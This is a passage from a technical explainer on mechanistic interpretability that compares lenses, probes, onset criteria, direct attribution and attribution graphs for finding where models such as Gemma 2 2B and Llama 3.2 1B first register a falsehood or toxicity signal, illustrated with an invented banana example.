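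When intermediate layers store the signal in another format, the lens detects it too late. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared the lens with a nonlinear probe on five kinds of task in Gemma 2 2B. The lens scored zero on all five up to layer 15, and its accuracy rose sharply only between layers 18 and 24 of 26. On sequence tasks, the nonlinear probe reached 91% at layer 5, while the lens reached 60% at layer 20. Neither layer reliably shows when the model computed the answer, because the probe may have done the computation itself and the lens may have detected the answer only after the model converted it into a prediction.

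The *tuned lens* tries to fix the format problem by learning a linear map and an offset for each layer:

$$z^{\ell} = W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(M_\ell\, x_T^{\ell} + b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts $M_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to match the model's final predictions. Ideally, the resulting map only translates, but it may again learn the task itself. If statements with "red" usually end in "No" in the training texts, the map can predict "No" from the word "red" before the model has compared "red" with anything.

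Both lenses read predictions of the next token, so they suit a logit target at the last token much better than a falsehood signal at "red". The next token after "red" is punctuation, whether or not the statement is true. A researcher can also put a direction such as $d$ through the logit lens, in place of an activation, to see which words it promotes. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva did this with their directions for AI-written text. Words such as "utilizing" and "endeavors" ranked high in all four models they compared. They also found fragments such as "baugh" and "ermanent" at single layers, and warn that tokens that appear at only one layer are likely to be artifacts.

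### Criteria for onset

Once there is a curve, someone has to decide where on it the signal begins. Let $D_\ell$ be the false-minus-true difference after layer $\ell$, and $c_\ell$ the largest difference that a control would plausibly produce there. There are at least four candidates for the onset layer:

- the first layer above the control, or the smallest $\ell$ with $D_\ell > c_\ell$;
- the steepest single-layer rise, or the $\ell$ with the largest $D_\ell - D_{\ell-1}$;
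- the peak, or the $\ell$ with the largest $D_\ell$;
- the first layer at which changing the signal changes the model's output.

The causal criterion in the last line needs interventions, and it can give a much later layer than a probe would. The other three need only the curve. For the banana example and for the plain transformer of Qiao and colleagues, with accuracy in place of $D_\ell$, they give:

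| Criterion | Banana example | Hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| First layer above the control | 5 | 0 |
| Steepest single-layer rise | 6 | 10 |
| Peak | 6, tied with 7 | 10 |

(The banana example counts layers from 1, and the hidden-number study counts from 0.)

The first layer above the control is closest to the everyday meaning of "first" and is the natural criterion for finding the earliest writer, but it is also the most sensitive to faint traces and to the choice of control. In the hidden-number task, the 19.4% at layer 0 is too far above 12.5% to be sampling error, given about 2,000 test examples. It probably isn't retrieval either, because the filler text was a repeated passage, and a head that spreads its attention over everything would pick up a slight trace of the number. Consistent with this explanation, accuracy at the first layer stayed at chance in the three models where that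 layer could see only a limited window of recent tokens. The trace had almost gone by layer 2, and the number became easy to read only at layers 9 and 10.

In the banana example, layer 5 counts as the onset only if the control stays below 1.6. If shuffled labels sometimes gave differences of 2, the first layer above the control would be layer 6.

Choosing the layer with the steepest rise avoids faint traces and finds the layer that contributed most. But the margin can be small. Layer 6 has a rise of 1.8 and the next largest is 1.6, so a different sample of prompts could easily reverse the order. The calculation is worth repeating on resampled prompts to see how often the same layer has the steepest rise. If a signal builds up evenly over ten layers, one step will still be the steepest, but it won't mean much. The criterion also works less well with accuracy, because a curve that has reached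 95% can't rise much further, however much later layers add to the signal.

The peak is a good place to read the signal, but it doesn't reliably show where the signal started, because the stream there may be carrying something that much earlier layers wrote. Tracing the signal requires explaining both layers 5 and 6, which together supply the whole 3.4.

### Belief points in Gemma and Llama

Palit and colleagues use a version of the steepest rise. They define the *belief point* as the layer with the largest single-step increase in the average probe score of the positive class, for example the toxic sentences. Their reason for not taking the most accurate layer is that it may only be retaining what earlier layers wrote. They do also require the belief point to have an accuracy within a few percentage points of the best layer's, so the criterion is a mixture, and it excludes early layers where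 the signal is rising but still weak. Their belief points for four concepts, from the earliest in Gemma to the latest, and the probe's accuracy at each:

| Concept | Layer in Gemma 2 2B (of 26) | Layer in Llama 3.2 1B (of 16) | Accuracy in Gemma | Accuracy in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 14 | 1 | 88.2% | 55.2% |
| Reasoning | 15 | 9 | 87.6% | 76.5% |
| Sentiment | 21 | 15 | 80.1% | 63.0% |
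| Toxicity | 22 | 14 | 90.0% | 90.9% |

These results don't show that Llama detects falsehood at layer 1. The two classes were the same size, so the probe's 55.2% accuracy is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy for truthfulness in Llama was also nearly flat across layers, so the location of any belief point is close to arbitrary.

The definition also uses only the positive class's scores. If the scores of toxic and polite sentences rise together, the belief point reflects that rise even though the gap between them hasn't changed. This matters for the reasoning result in Gemma. Measured from its starting value, the score on reasoning prompts fell below zero between layers 6 and 14 and recovered at layer 15, the belief point. Palit and colleagues think the model was combining facts in those layers. But in their later experiments, the average score on reasoning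 prompts was still negative at layer 15, at −21.4. The steepest rise there may be the end of a dip that had little to do with reasoning. Plotting the difference between the two classes across layers would help settle this.

The toxicity score rises most steeply at layer 22, near the end of the network, but toxic and polite sentences are already linearly separable in early layers. Palit and colleagues also used the transcoder features active in each prompt's attribution graph to predict how confidently the probe would classify that prompt. The rank correlation between predicted and actual confidence was above 0.66 at every layer and peaked at 0.86 at layer 10. The predictions depended mostly on the two layer-0 features for rude words. When either was active, the predicted score shifted by more than 17 points.

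Whether Gemma first detects toxicity at layer 0 or at layer 22 depends on the condition being detected. Layer 0 is a good answer if the condition is that the sentence contains an insulting word, because recognizing a word takes little computation and the identity of the token is easiest to read in the earliest layers. If the condition is that the sentence is hostile, the layer-0 features aren't enough evidence of detection, because they would presumably respond to the same word in a dictionary entry.

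The rise at layer 22 also doesn't show that the model judges hostility there. Later layers might only be amplifying the signal from rude words, and some of the increase could come from a longer residual stream vector, since the scores are raw dot products. In the attribution graphs for one representative prompt per concept, the features changed quickly between early layers, but from about layers 8 to 12 onwards, graphs for adjacent layers had an overlap of about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. Late layers therefore seem to add few new features, which is some evidence for amplification, though the overlap measure ignores how strong the features are.

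Better contrast pairs could separate these possibilities. If the signal tracks hostility, it should be high for a polite threat and low for a slur that a linguist is discussing. The first layer where both hold would be a more convincing onset than layer 0 or layer 22.

### Why weights over all layers don't locate the onset

Instead of comparing a probe per layer, a researcher might give one classifier the scores from all layers and see which it relies on. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva built their detector of AI-written text this way. They took the average activation of a text at each layer of GPT-Neo 2.7B, calculated its cosine with that layer's direction, and trained a logistic regression on the full set of cosines. To see which layers mattered, they multiplied the size of each weight by the spread of the score it applies to:

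$$c_\ell = |w_\ell|\, \sigma_\ell$$

On the MIRAGE benchmark, the largest values were at layers 29 to 31. On DetectRL, they were at layers 0 to 2, 14 to 18, and 21. Both analyses used the same language model and tested for the same condition, that a machine wrote the text. The comparison is imperfect because the texts differ and the MIRAGE analysis adds up three directions per layer. Still, if the weights showed where the model begins to register machine writing, it would be odd for that location to move from the first layers to the last. Vishnyakov and Gaintseva reasonably use the weights to explain their detector, and they make no claim about where the signal first appears.

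The weights on each layer's score can't show where the signal first appears, partly because neighbouring layers hold nearly the same information, as *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) points out. Suppose the scores at layers 10 and 11 are identical. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 then give the same classifications. The usual penalty on squared weights would lead to 1 and 1, but if noise made the scores differ slightly, either layer could get the larger weight. The paper also argues that a real effect should vary smoothly from layer to layer, so isolated spikes in the weights are suspect.

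The other reason is that a classifier can use one layer to remove noise from another, just as a linear probe can with two coordinates of the stream. If layer 6 holds the falsehood signal plus topic noise and layer 4 holds only the noise, the best weights are 1 for layer 6 and −1 for layer 4. If the two scores vary by similar amounts, the layers will look about equally important by $c_\ell$, although layer 4 contains no falsehood signal.

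Adding layers one at a time avoids most of this. Tenney and colleagues did so with BERT, an early transformer, in an influential 2019 study. They reported weights over all layers, but they also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each new layer improved the score. Parts of speech became readable in early layers, sentence structure somewhat later, and links between mentions of the same person or thing later still.

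## Finding the components that write the signal directly

In the banana example, layers 5 and 6 raise the signal and layer 8 lowers it. *Direct attribution* can show which attention heads or MLPs in those layers were responsible, which the layer-by-layer curve can't. It measures how much of each component's addition to the residual stream at the detection site points along the target direction.

### Splitting the signal into parts

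The residual stream is a sum, so its projection onto $d$ is a sum too:

$$d \cdot x_t^{\ell} = d \cdot e_t + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\Big(\sum_h d \cdot o_t^{k,h} + d \cdot m_t^{k}\Big)$$

Each term is one component's direct contribution, and the equality is exact.

Logits and feature inputs usually need more work, because they depend on the normalized stream. A typical normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's entries (some models skip this), divides by a measure $\rho$ of the vector's size, and multiplies each entry by a learned scale. Only the division is nonlinear. A researcher can fold the other operations into the target vector, giving $\tilde{d}$, and hold $\rho$ at the value it had when the model ran on the prompt:

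$$s = \frac{\tilde{d} \cdot x}{\rho} = \sum_c \frac{\tilde{d} \cdot c}{\rho}$$

Here $c$ runs over the outputs of all components. The parts again add up to the signal, apart from any constant offset.

When the target is a logit, or a difference between two logits, the method is called *direct logit attribution*. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) traces it back to Elhage and colleagues, among others. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes it as an extension of the logit lens, applied to one component's output instead of the whole stream. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, used it to study how models label sentences after seeing a few labelled examples in the prompt. The contributions of all heads and MLPs added up to the model's own logit to within 0.05 nats. (A nat is a unit of log-probability, and a difference of 1 nat makes one answer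 about 2.7 times as likely as another.)

Freezing $\rho$ makes the components' contributions sum to the signal, but a contribution is then not the amount by which the signal would fall without that component. Suppose the stream is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, and the signal is the first coordinate divided by the length, or 0.6. A component that wrote $(0, 4)$ gets a contribution of 0 because it added nothing to the first coordinate. Without it, though, the stream would be $(3, 0)$ and the signal would be 1, so the component actually lowered the signal by 0.4 by making the stream longer.

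In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) compared each GPT-2 Small attention head's frozen contribution to the correct token's logit with the change in that logit when the head's output is subtracted before the final normalization. On average the two differed by 49% of the typical effect size. The discrepancy vanished after they fine-tuned the model to work without normalization. The error is proportional to the logit that remains after removing the head, so it is probably smaller for a difference between two logits, where any large shared part cancels. Still, the ranking of two heads with similar contributions is not very reliable.

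### The component table for the banana prompt

In the invented example, five components account for the whole signal at the color word after layer 8. Their contributions are raw projections onto $d$, so the calculation doesn't use a frozen denominator.

| Component | "red" (false) | "yellow" (true) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Head A, layer 5 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
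| MLP 6 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| Head B, layer 7 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| MLP 8 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Total | 4.0 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

Head B writes 0.9 on the false prompt and the same 0.9 for "yellow", so it does nothing to distinguish the false statement from the true one. It may respond to any color word, or to the question format. On the false prompt alone, it would look like an important source, since it supplies 0.9 of the 4.0.

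Head A and MLP 6 do write more for the false statement. Their differences add up to 3.4, which is more than the total difference of 2.6 because MLP 8 writes in the opposite direction. This makes percentages awkward, since MLP 6 would account for 69% of the difference, head A for 62% and MLP 8 for −31%.

MLP 8 suppresses the signal, much more strongly when the signal is high. It may be reading the signal and removing part of it, or it may be responding to something else that differs between the prompts. The table isn't enough to tell which.

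The embedding row is a check on the target direction $d$. A large difference in that row would mean that $d$ partly encodes the words themselves. The embeddings of "red" and "yellow" differ, but not along $d$.

A researcher should also calculate the same rows for the control prompts. If head A also writes about 1.8 for "The color of a banana is not red", it probably responds to the unusual pairing rather than to falsehood.

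Tables for real models tend to be longer, with the signal spread more evenly across components. In Gao and Gao's work, no head directly contributed more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats needed at least seven heads. A change of 1.3 nats between two prompts needed at least four, because one head's contribution could go from −0.2 to 0.2. About two dozen heads suppressed whichever label the model had seen most recently. Removing them nearly tripled the average margin in favour of the correct label, but left the model biased towards the most recent one. A component that opposes the signal may therefore be correcting an error elsewhere.

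### From heads to features

When the target is the input to an SAE feature, Kissane and colleagues call the method *direct feature attribution*. Their SAEs read the heads' outputs laid end to end, before the matrix $W_O$, so the encoder has a separate slice $w_{i,j}$ for each head $j$, and the input to feature $i$ is

$$h_i = \sum_j w_{i,j} \cdot y_j + b_i$$

where $y_j$ is the output of head $j$. The term $w_{i,j} \cdot y_j$ is that head's contribution on this prompt.

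They used the decoder to estimate which heads a feature belongs to in general. The longer a head's slice of the decoder vector relative to the other heads' slices, the more of the feature they assigned to that head. They inspected the top ten features for each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. So calling head A a falsehood head would be risky, even if it writes the falsehood signal on every banana prompt.

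MLPs need a different treatment, because one MLP can combine many features nonlinearly. Dunefsky and colleagues replace the MLP with a transcoder. If feature $j$ has activation $z_j$ and decoder vector $v_j$, its contribution to the target direction, or to the input of a later feature $i$ at the same token, is

$$z_j\,(v_j \cdot d) \qquad \text{or} \qquad z_j\,(v_j \cdot w_{\text{enc},i})$$

The activation depends on the prompt. The dot product depends only on the weights.

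Suppose a transcoder for MLP 6 has a feature that is active only for mismatched colors. Its activation on the false prompt is 3 and its decoder has a dot product of 0.6 with $d$, so it contributes 1.8. A second feature, active for any color word, contributes 0.2 on both prompts. The transcoder's constant term and reconstruction error together supply the remaining 0.1 on each prompt. The total is MLP 6's contribution of 2.1 on the false prompt and 0.3 on the other, and the whole difference comes from the mismatch feature.

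This split depends on the transcoder as well as the model. For a prompt on which a model predicted "red", *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found transcoder features that replaced several active neurons and had weights close to combinations of those neurons' weights. Counting features would therefore give a different number of components that write the signal than counting neurons would, even for the same computation.

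A feature can also have different sources on different prompts. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, grouped the texts that activate a feature by which earlier features and heads contributed. In Gemma 2 2B, features in layer 0 averaged 1.05 groups, and features in layer 7 averaged 4.5. Averaging attributions over all of a feature's texts could therefore blend several mechanisms. The sources can also be more informative than the activations. One layer-12 feature seemed to have no clear pattern until the researchers isolated the earlier tokens that contributed through attention heads. They then saw that it responded to things the text had already mentioned or had marked with words such as "the" or "this".

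### Attribution from weights alone

The *virtual weight* between two features is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder with the later feature's encoder. It doesn't depend on the prompt, so researchers can calculate it for any pair of features without running the model.

An analysis that doesn't depend on the prompt is attractive because attribution on one prompt shows only what wrote the signal there. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment on a single text, which might show that a feature for Polish surnames activates a later feature, but not whether English surnames would also activate it. They also took the dot product of a feature's encoder with every token embedding in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to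 certain European surnames, mostly Polish ones.

A researcher could rank every transcoder feature by $v_j \cdot d$ to find features that may write the falsehood signal, but dot products between unrelated features can also be large. Suppose three features have decoder vectors of length 1 in a two-dimensional space, at 120 degrees to one another. A later feature should respond only to the first, so its encoder equals the first feature's decoder. Its virtual weight from the first feature is 1, but its virtual weight from each of the other two is −0.5.

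*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these accidental connections *interference weights*. Superposition makes them unavoidable, even if a researcher has found exactly the right features. They do little harm to the model's predictions if the features involved are rarely active together.

Discarding small weights doesn't remove the interference. When Olah and colleagues compressed 128 features into 16 dimensions, the real and accidental weights overlapped in size. They had chosen the circuit that the toy model was trained to imitate, so they could compare each learned weight with an ideal one. In a language model, nobody knows the ideal weights. Under their alternative definition, a weight is interference if removing it doesn't make the model's predictions worse.

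*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) applied the alternative definition to a one-layer transformer trained on text. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" to the output promoted "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that weight had an effect, it made the prediction worse. The researchers then scored all virtual weights by how much each changed the output probabilities. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. But the model's 2.9 million parameters had expanded to about 331 million virtual weights, and nearly half of a random sample helped the predictions on average, so tens of millions of useful weights remained.

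A cheaper correction is to multiply each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how often the two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

where $i$ is the earlier feature, $j$ the later one, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over a large sample of text. The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this ranking filtered out many unrelated concepts. It has two weaknesses. Some connections with tiny virtual weights rank high just because the features often occur together. And an earlier feature that reliably switches the later one off scores zero, because the two are never active at once.

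Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) tested whether these corrected weights help to identify what a feature does. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to pick the one in each group whose activation, if altered, would change a model's answer. When Claude saw only example texts, the right feature's average rank was 0.457, where 0 means always first and random guessing gives 0.5. Adding each feature's strongest corrected connections improved the rank to 0.381. The gain was modest and the test small, but looking at downstream connections makes sense because two features can respond to the same texts and affect different parts of the model.

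Golimblevskaia and colleagues deal with interference differently. They keep only connections that are statistical outliers, use them to predict which tokens activate a feature, and then run the model to check. They confirmed descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. A feature passed only if it activated on a token without relying on context. A falsehood feature would fail this test, because "red" is false only after something like "banana". Weights alone are therefore likely to work worst for context-dependent features, which matter most for tracing a detection signal.

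Future methods may filter out interference better. In a toy model with known interference, *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learned which virtual weights to keep, and the pruned network had a lower loss than the original. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), it is still unknown whether methods that decompose a model's weights directly can separate real connections from interference. For now, virtual weights are most useful for suggesting candidate writers. Attribution on actual prompts can then eliminate many of them, since an inactive feature contributes nothing, however large its weight.

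### Misleading entries

A constant writer such as head B is easy to recognize in a table with a column for each prompt, but on a single prompt it can look like part of the explanation. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme case in a four-layer model. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicted "bottom", and direct attribution credited a first-layer head with favouring "bottom" over "top". The researchers then gave that head inputs from 300 unrelated texts. Its credit stayed about the same, so it couldn't have been using the prompt. The credit of the other heads they tested changed sharply.

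Six of the eight heads two layers later wrote in the opposite direction to this head, and together they cancelled about 91% of its output. Across ordinary training texts, the head's contribution to the model's choice between its top two predictions had a correlation of −0.70 with theirs. A strong negative correlation like this is a sign that components are cancelling each other, as is a vector that enters the stream at one layer and has largely disappeared a few layers later.

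Contrast pairs don't remove this problem. If a head writes 3 for false statements and 1 for true ones, and a later MLP writes −3 and −1, both appear to distinguish the statements, with differences of 2 and −2, but together they leave the final signal unchanged. A component between them may still have used the signal, so it would be wrong to discard the pair without checking. In the banana example, MLP 8 cancels less than a quarter of the difference that head A and MLP 6 wrote.

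If the target is the input to a feature, the feature's activation threshold complicates the analysis. Suppose a later feature reads the stream along $d$ with a bias of −2, ignoring normalization. Its input, including the bias, is 2.0 for "red" and −0.6 for "yellow", so its activations are 2.0 and 0. The inputs differ by 2.6, but the activations differ by only 2.0. With a bias of −3.5, the feature would be weakly active for "red", at 0.5, and removing head B's 0.9 would switch it off. The feature would then depend on head B even though head B's output doesn't distinguish false statements from true ones.

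Turner and colleagues describe a feature in which both the threshold and cancelling inputs matter. It activates strongly on line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive virtual weights come from token positions. Those weights were misleading because position also reached the feature through attention heads with the opposite effect, and the two inputs added up to a roughly constant amount. Attention to nearby code pushed the feature over its threshold. It supplied a similar push at other whitespace tokens, but strong negative weights from those tokens, which a list of the largest positive contributions would omit, kept the feature mostly inactive there.

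Direct attribution also gives no credit to components that act only through others. In the circuit that Gao and Gao describe, about twenty middle-layer heads write the class of each example sentence, such as complaint or compliment, at the label that follows it. Heads at the end of the prompt then use this information to select which labels to attend to. Replacing one example sentence with one from the opposite class shifted the margin by 2.87 nats, and 2.35 nats of that shift passed through what later heads read at the labels to make this selection. Attribution at the final token misses the twenty heads' writes because they occur at other token positions.

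The same can happen at a single token. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a head's output may align with the answer only after a later MLP has transformed it. For example, a head in layer 3 that copied "banana" to the color word could have a 0 in the table even if MLP 6 depended on its output.

Removing the component can reveal this, because the signal changes even though the component's direct contribution is near zero. The problem is common enough that Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature's direct contribution predicted the effect of removing it less well than its influence over all paths did. To find what MLP 6 depended on, a researcher can repeat the attribution with the input to its mismatch feature as the new target.

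## Tracing the writers back to earlier features

A researcher can next split the input to MLP 6's mismatch feature into contributions from earlier features, then split the input to each of those features in the same way. Kissane and colleagues used a forerunner of today's method, called recursive direct feature attribution, to trace attention features back through GPT-2 Small.

An *attribution graph* applies the same idea to every feature active on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and the weight of each edge is how much one node contributed to another's input.

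### Building the graph

Ameisen and colleagues build a graph in five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record its attention weights, normalization denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Replace every MLP with transcoder features. The features never reproduce an MLP's output exactly, so add an *error node* at each layer and token to supply the difference.
3. Hold the attention weights and denominators at their recorded values.
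4. Calculate the edges into the target from all earlier nodes, then the edges into each active feature.
5. Prune the nodes and edges that matter little to the target.

With the error nodes in place, the rebuilt model has exactly the same activations and output as the original on this prompt. Every path back through the graph ends at a token embedding or at an error node. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the features can't explain them.

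Take a source feature $s$ at token $p$ in layer $\ell_s$, and a target feature $t$ at token $q$ in layer $\ell_t$. The weight of the edge between them is

$$E_{s \to t} = z_s \sum_{k=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} w_{\text{enc},t}^{\top}\; J_{(k,p) \to (\ell_t,q)}\; v_s^{k}$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activation, $v_s^k$ is the vector it writes to the MLP output of layer $k$, and $w_{\text{enc},t}$ is the target's encoder vector. An ordinary transcoder feature writes to one layer, so its sum has one term. A cross-layer feature can have a term for every layer up to the target.

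The matrix $J$, a Jacobian, describes how a small change in the stream at $p$ after layer $k$ would change the stream at $q$ where the target reads it. The calculation treats attention weights, denominators and MLP outputs as constants, which programmers arrange with a "stop-gradient" operation. $J$ therefore covers only routes that pass through no other feature. With one attention layer in between, and ignoring normalization, it is

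$$J = \delta_{pq}\, I + \sum_h A^{h}_{q,p}\, W^{h}_{OV}$$

where $\delta_{pq}$ is 1 if $p$ and $q$ are the same token and 0 otherwise. The first term is what stays at the token, and the second is what the heads carry from $p$ to $q$.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains that one backward pass from a target node gives the weights of all the edges into it, so the edges don't need separate calculations even when a prompt has thousands of active features.

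For the mismatch feature in MLP 6, the invented edges might look like this:

| Source | "red" (false) | "yellow" (true) |
|---|---|---|
| "banana" feature, carried to the color word by head A | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| Color feature at the color word | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Error nodes | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Constant | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Total input | 3.0 | −0.2 |

The feature is off for "yellow", so a graph of that prompt alone would leave it out. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts and looking at features that are active in at least one prompt of each pair.

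Most of the difference comes from the first row. The text before the color word is the same in both prompts, so the "banana" feature has the same activation in both, and only head A's attention to it can have changed. The graph takes that attention as given, so it doesn't explain it.

If the feature responds to mismatches in general, the model must compare the two words earlier. Like a linear probe, a feature can't separate the false pairs from the true ones if its input is just a number for the fruit plus a number for the color.

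Ameisen and colleagues describe how a model gets around the same constraint to add numbers. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it activates features for particular combinations, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and these activate features for sums ending in 5. A falsehood graph might similarly contain a "banana and red" feature before any general mismatch feature. If it doesn't, the comparison probably happened in an attention head or in something the transcoder didn't capture.

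### Pruning, errors and scores

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the target over all paths. They take the absolute values of the edges and scale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of every node on every other is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

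If a feature supplies 40% of the target's input, and half of that feature's input comes from an earlier feature, the earlier feature has an influence of 0.2 on the target through this route. The default pruning settings typically remove about 90% of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour.

Pruning makes the first trace of a signal harder to find because it removes faint early contributions first. A graph for one acronym prompt had 55 nodes at the default threshold and 236 at a looser one. Loosening the threshold is a useful way to check whether the apparent starting point moves to an earlier layer.

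Researchers use two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The *completeness score* is the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than errors, with influential nodes counting for more. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the target that comes from the token embeddings through features alone.

In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders for the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base and scored them on 100 prompts. Their method fixes the total number of active features per token but lets the number in each layer vary. It scored 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement, compared with 0.894 and 0.577 when every layer had the same number of active features. A version with the more common JumpReLU activation scored 0.897 and 0.589, although it reconstructed the MLP outputs worst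 of all. The JumpReLU version had about 25% more active features per token, which gave the graph more routes that avoid errors.

An explanation with a completeness score of 0.9 can still leave much out. The transcoder behind that score left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, and errors compound along a path. If features account for 90% of the influence at each step, only 59% of it passes through features alone over five steps.

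This compounding favours transcoders that produce short paths. In Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a cross-layer and a per-layer transcoder had similar completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but very different replacement scores (0.61 and 0.37). The average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer one. Since $0.80^{2.3}$ is about 0.60 and $0.78^{3.7}$ is about 0.40, path length alone could account for most of the gap.

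A good average also doesn't guarantee a good result on a particular prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled capitals, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, which hid the origin of the refusal features visible at the end of the prompt. Anyone who took the first visible refusal feature as the start of detection could have placed the start too late.

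### Starting from a probe

Most attribution graphs explain an output token. To explain a detection signal, a researcher can make the projection $d \cdot x_t^{\ell}$ the target instead. $d$ then replaces the target's encoder vector in the edge formula, and nothing else has to change. Palit and colleagues call this *Concept-Targeted Attribution*.

They used it to test whether detecting a concept and choosing the next token depend on different features. For 50 prompts per concept, they built one graph from the probe and one from the next token, and pruned each to the features behind 80% of the effect on its target. They then removed three sets of features in turn: those only in the probe graph, those only in the token graph, and those in both. The table gives the average probe score after each removal and, in brackets, the share of prompts on which the most likely token changed.

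| Concept and model | Nothing removed | Probe-only features removed | Token-only features removed | Shared features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Gemma 2 2B | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Truthfulness, Gemma 2 2B | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |
| Toxicity, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.43 | −0.10 (0%) | 0.43 (100%) | 0.67 (78%) |
| Truthfulness, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.11 | 0.11 (0%) | 0.09 (100%) | 0.08 (17%) |

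The toxicity results for Gemma appear to show a clean separation between the features that affect the score and those that affect the token. Removing about 190 probe-only features cut the score by 60% and never changed the token, while removing about 350 token-only features changed the token every time and barely changed the score. The separation is weaker for truthfulness, where removing the probe-only features lowered the score by less than a third and changed the token on a quarter of the prompts.

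In Llama, toxicity follows much the same pattern, but the truthfulness result is nearly uninformative. The truthfulness probe was barely better than guessing, and only about 11 features were exclusive to its graph. Removing them lowered the score by 0.001, while removing the token-only features lowered it by 0.020.

Detection and output seem to use partly separate features, but they also share many. Palit and colleagues conclude that the features behind the probe score largely don't overlap with those that drive the output, which seems stronger than their counts support. In Gemma, about 47% of the features in the toxicity graphs were also in the token graphs, as were 53% of those in the truthfulness graphs. Removing these shared features lowered both scores more than removing the probe-only features did, and it eliminated 93% of the truthfulness score.

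### How much of the result follows from the selection

Features count as probe-only because the graphs show them having a large influence on the probe score and little on the token. If the graphs are even roughly right, removing these features must lower the score and leave the token unchanged. By the same reasoning, removing the token-only features should change the token and leave the score unchanged. Token-only features in layers above the probe couldn't affect its score even if the graphs were wrong.

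The experiment is therefore a decent test of whether the graphs predict the effects of removing features. It is much weaker evidence that the model has a separate mechanism for toxicity, because some set of features must write along any direction, and a randomly chosen one might well give a similar table.

The reasoning results in Gemma strengthen this suspicion. The average score there was already negative, so there was hardly a reasoning signal to explain. Removing the probe-only features still moved the score towards zero, from −21.4 to −16.4, and never changed the token. Palit and colleagues count this as the same separation.

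The published comparison lacks two controls that would help. Removing an equal number of random active features, matched by layer and activation, would show how much damage any such removal does. Building a graph from a random direction would show how much of the pattern comes from the selection. The size of the sets doesn't explain everything, though. The token-only sets were larger in Gemma, but for toxicity in Llama the token-only set was smaller, and removing it still changed every token.

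Some results also went against what selection would predict. Removing the shared features in Llama raised the toxicity score from 0.43 to 0.67. For sentiment in Llama, removing the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. That is about five times as far from zero as it started, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a rise towards zero. Frozen edge weights are evidently an unreliable guide to the effect of removing many features at once.

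The shape of a graph may also carry some information about a probe's accuracy. In Gemma, measures such as the concentration of influence predicted accuracy at each layer, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of this may be interpolation, because neighbouring layers have similar graphs and the training data could include neighbours of the test layers from the same concept. In Llama, the correlation for differences between layers within a concept was only 0.34, with a confidence interval that included zero.

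### Where detection starts in a graph

Every path leads back to the embeddings or to an error node, so a researcher can't assume that the earliest node in a graph is the onset. In the banana graph, one path runs from the "banana" feature through head A to the mismatch feature. The "banana" feature contributes to the signal but doesn't detect falsehood, since it is equally active when the statement is true. A researcher has to test each feature on the path with the control prompts. The earliest one that tracks falsehood itself is the best candidate for the onset.

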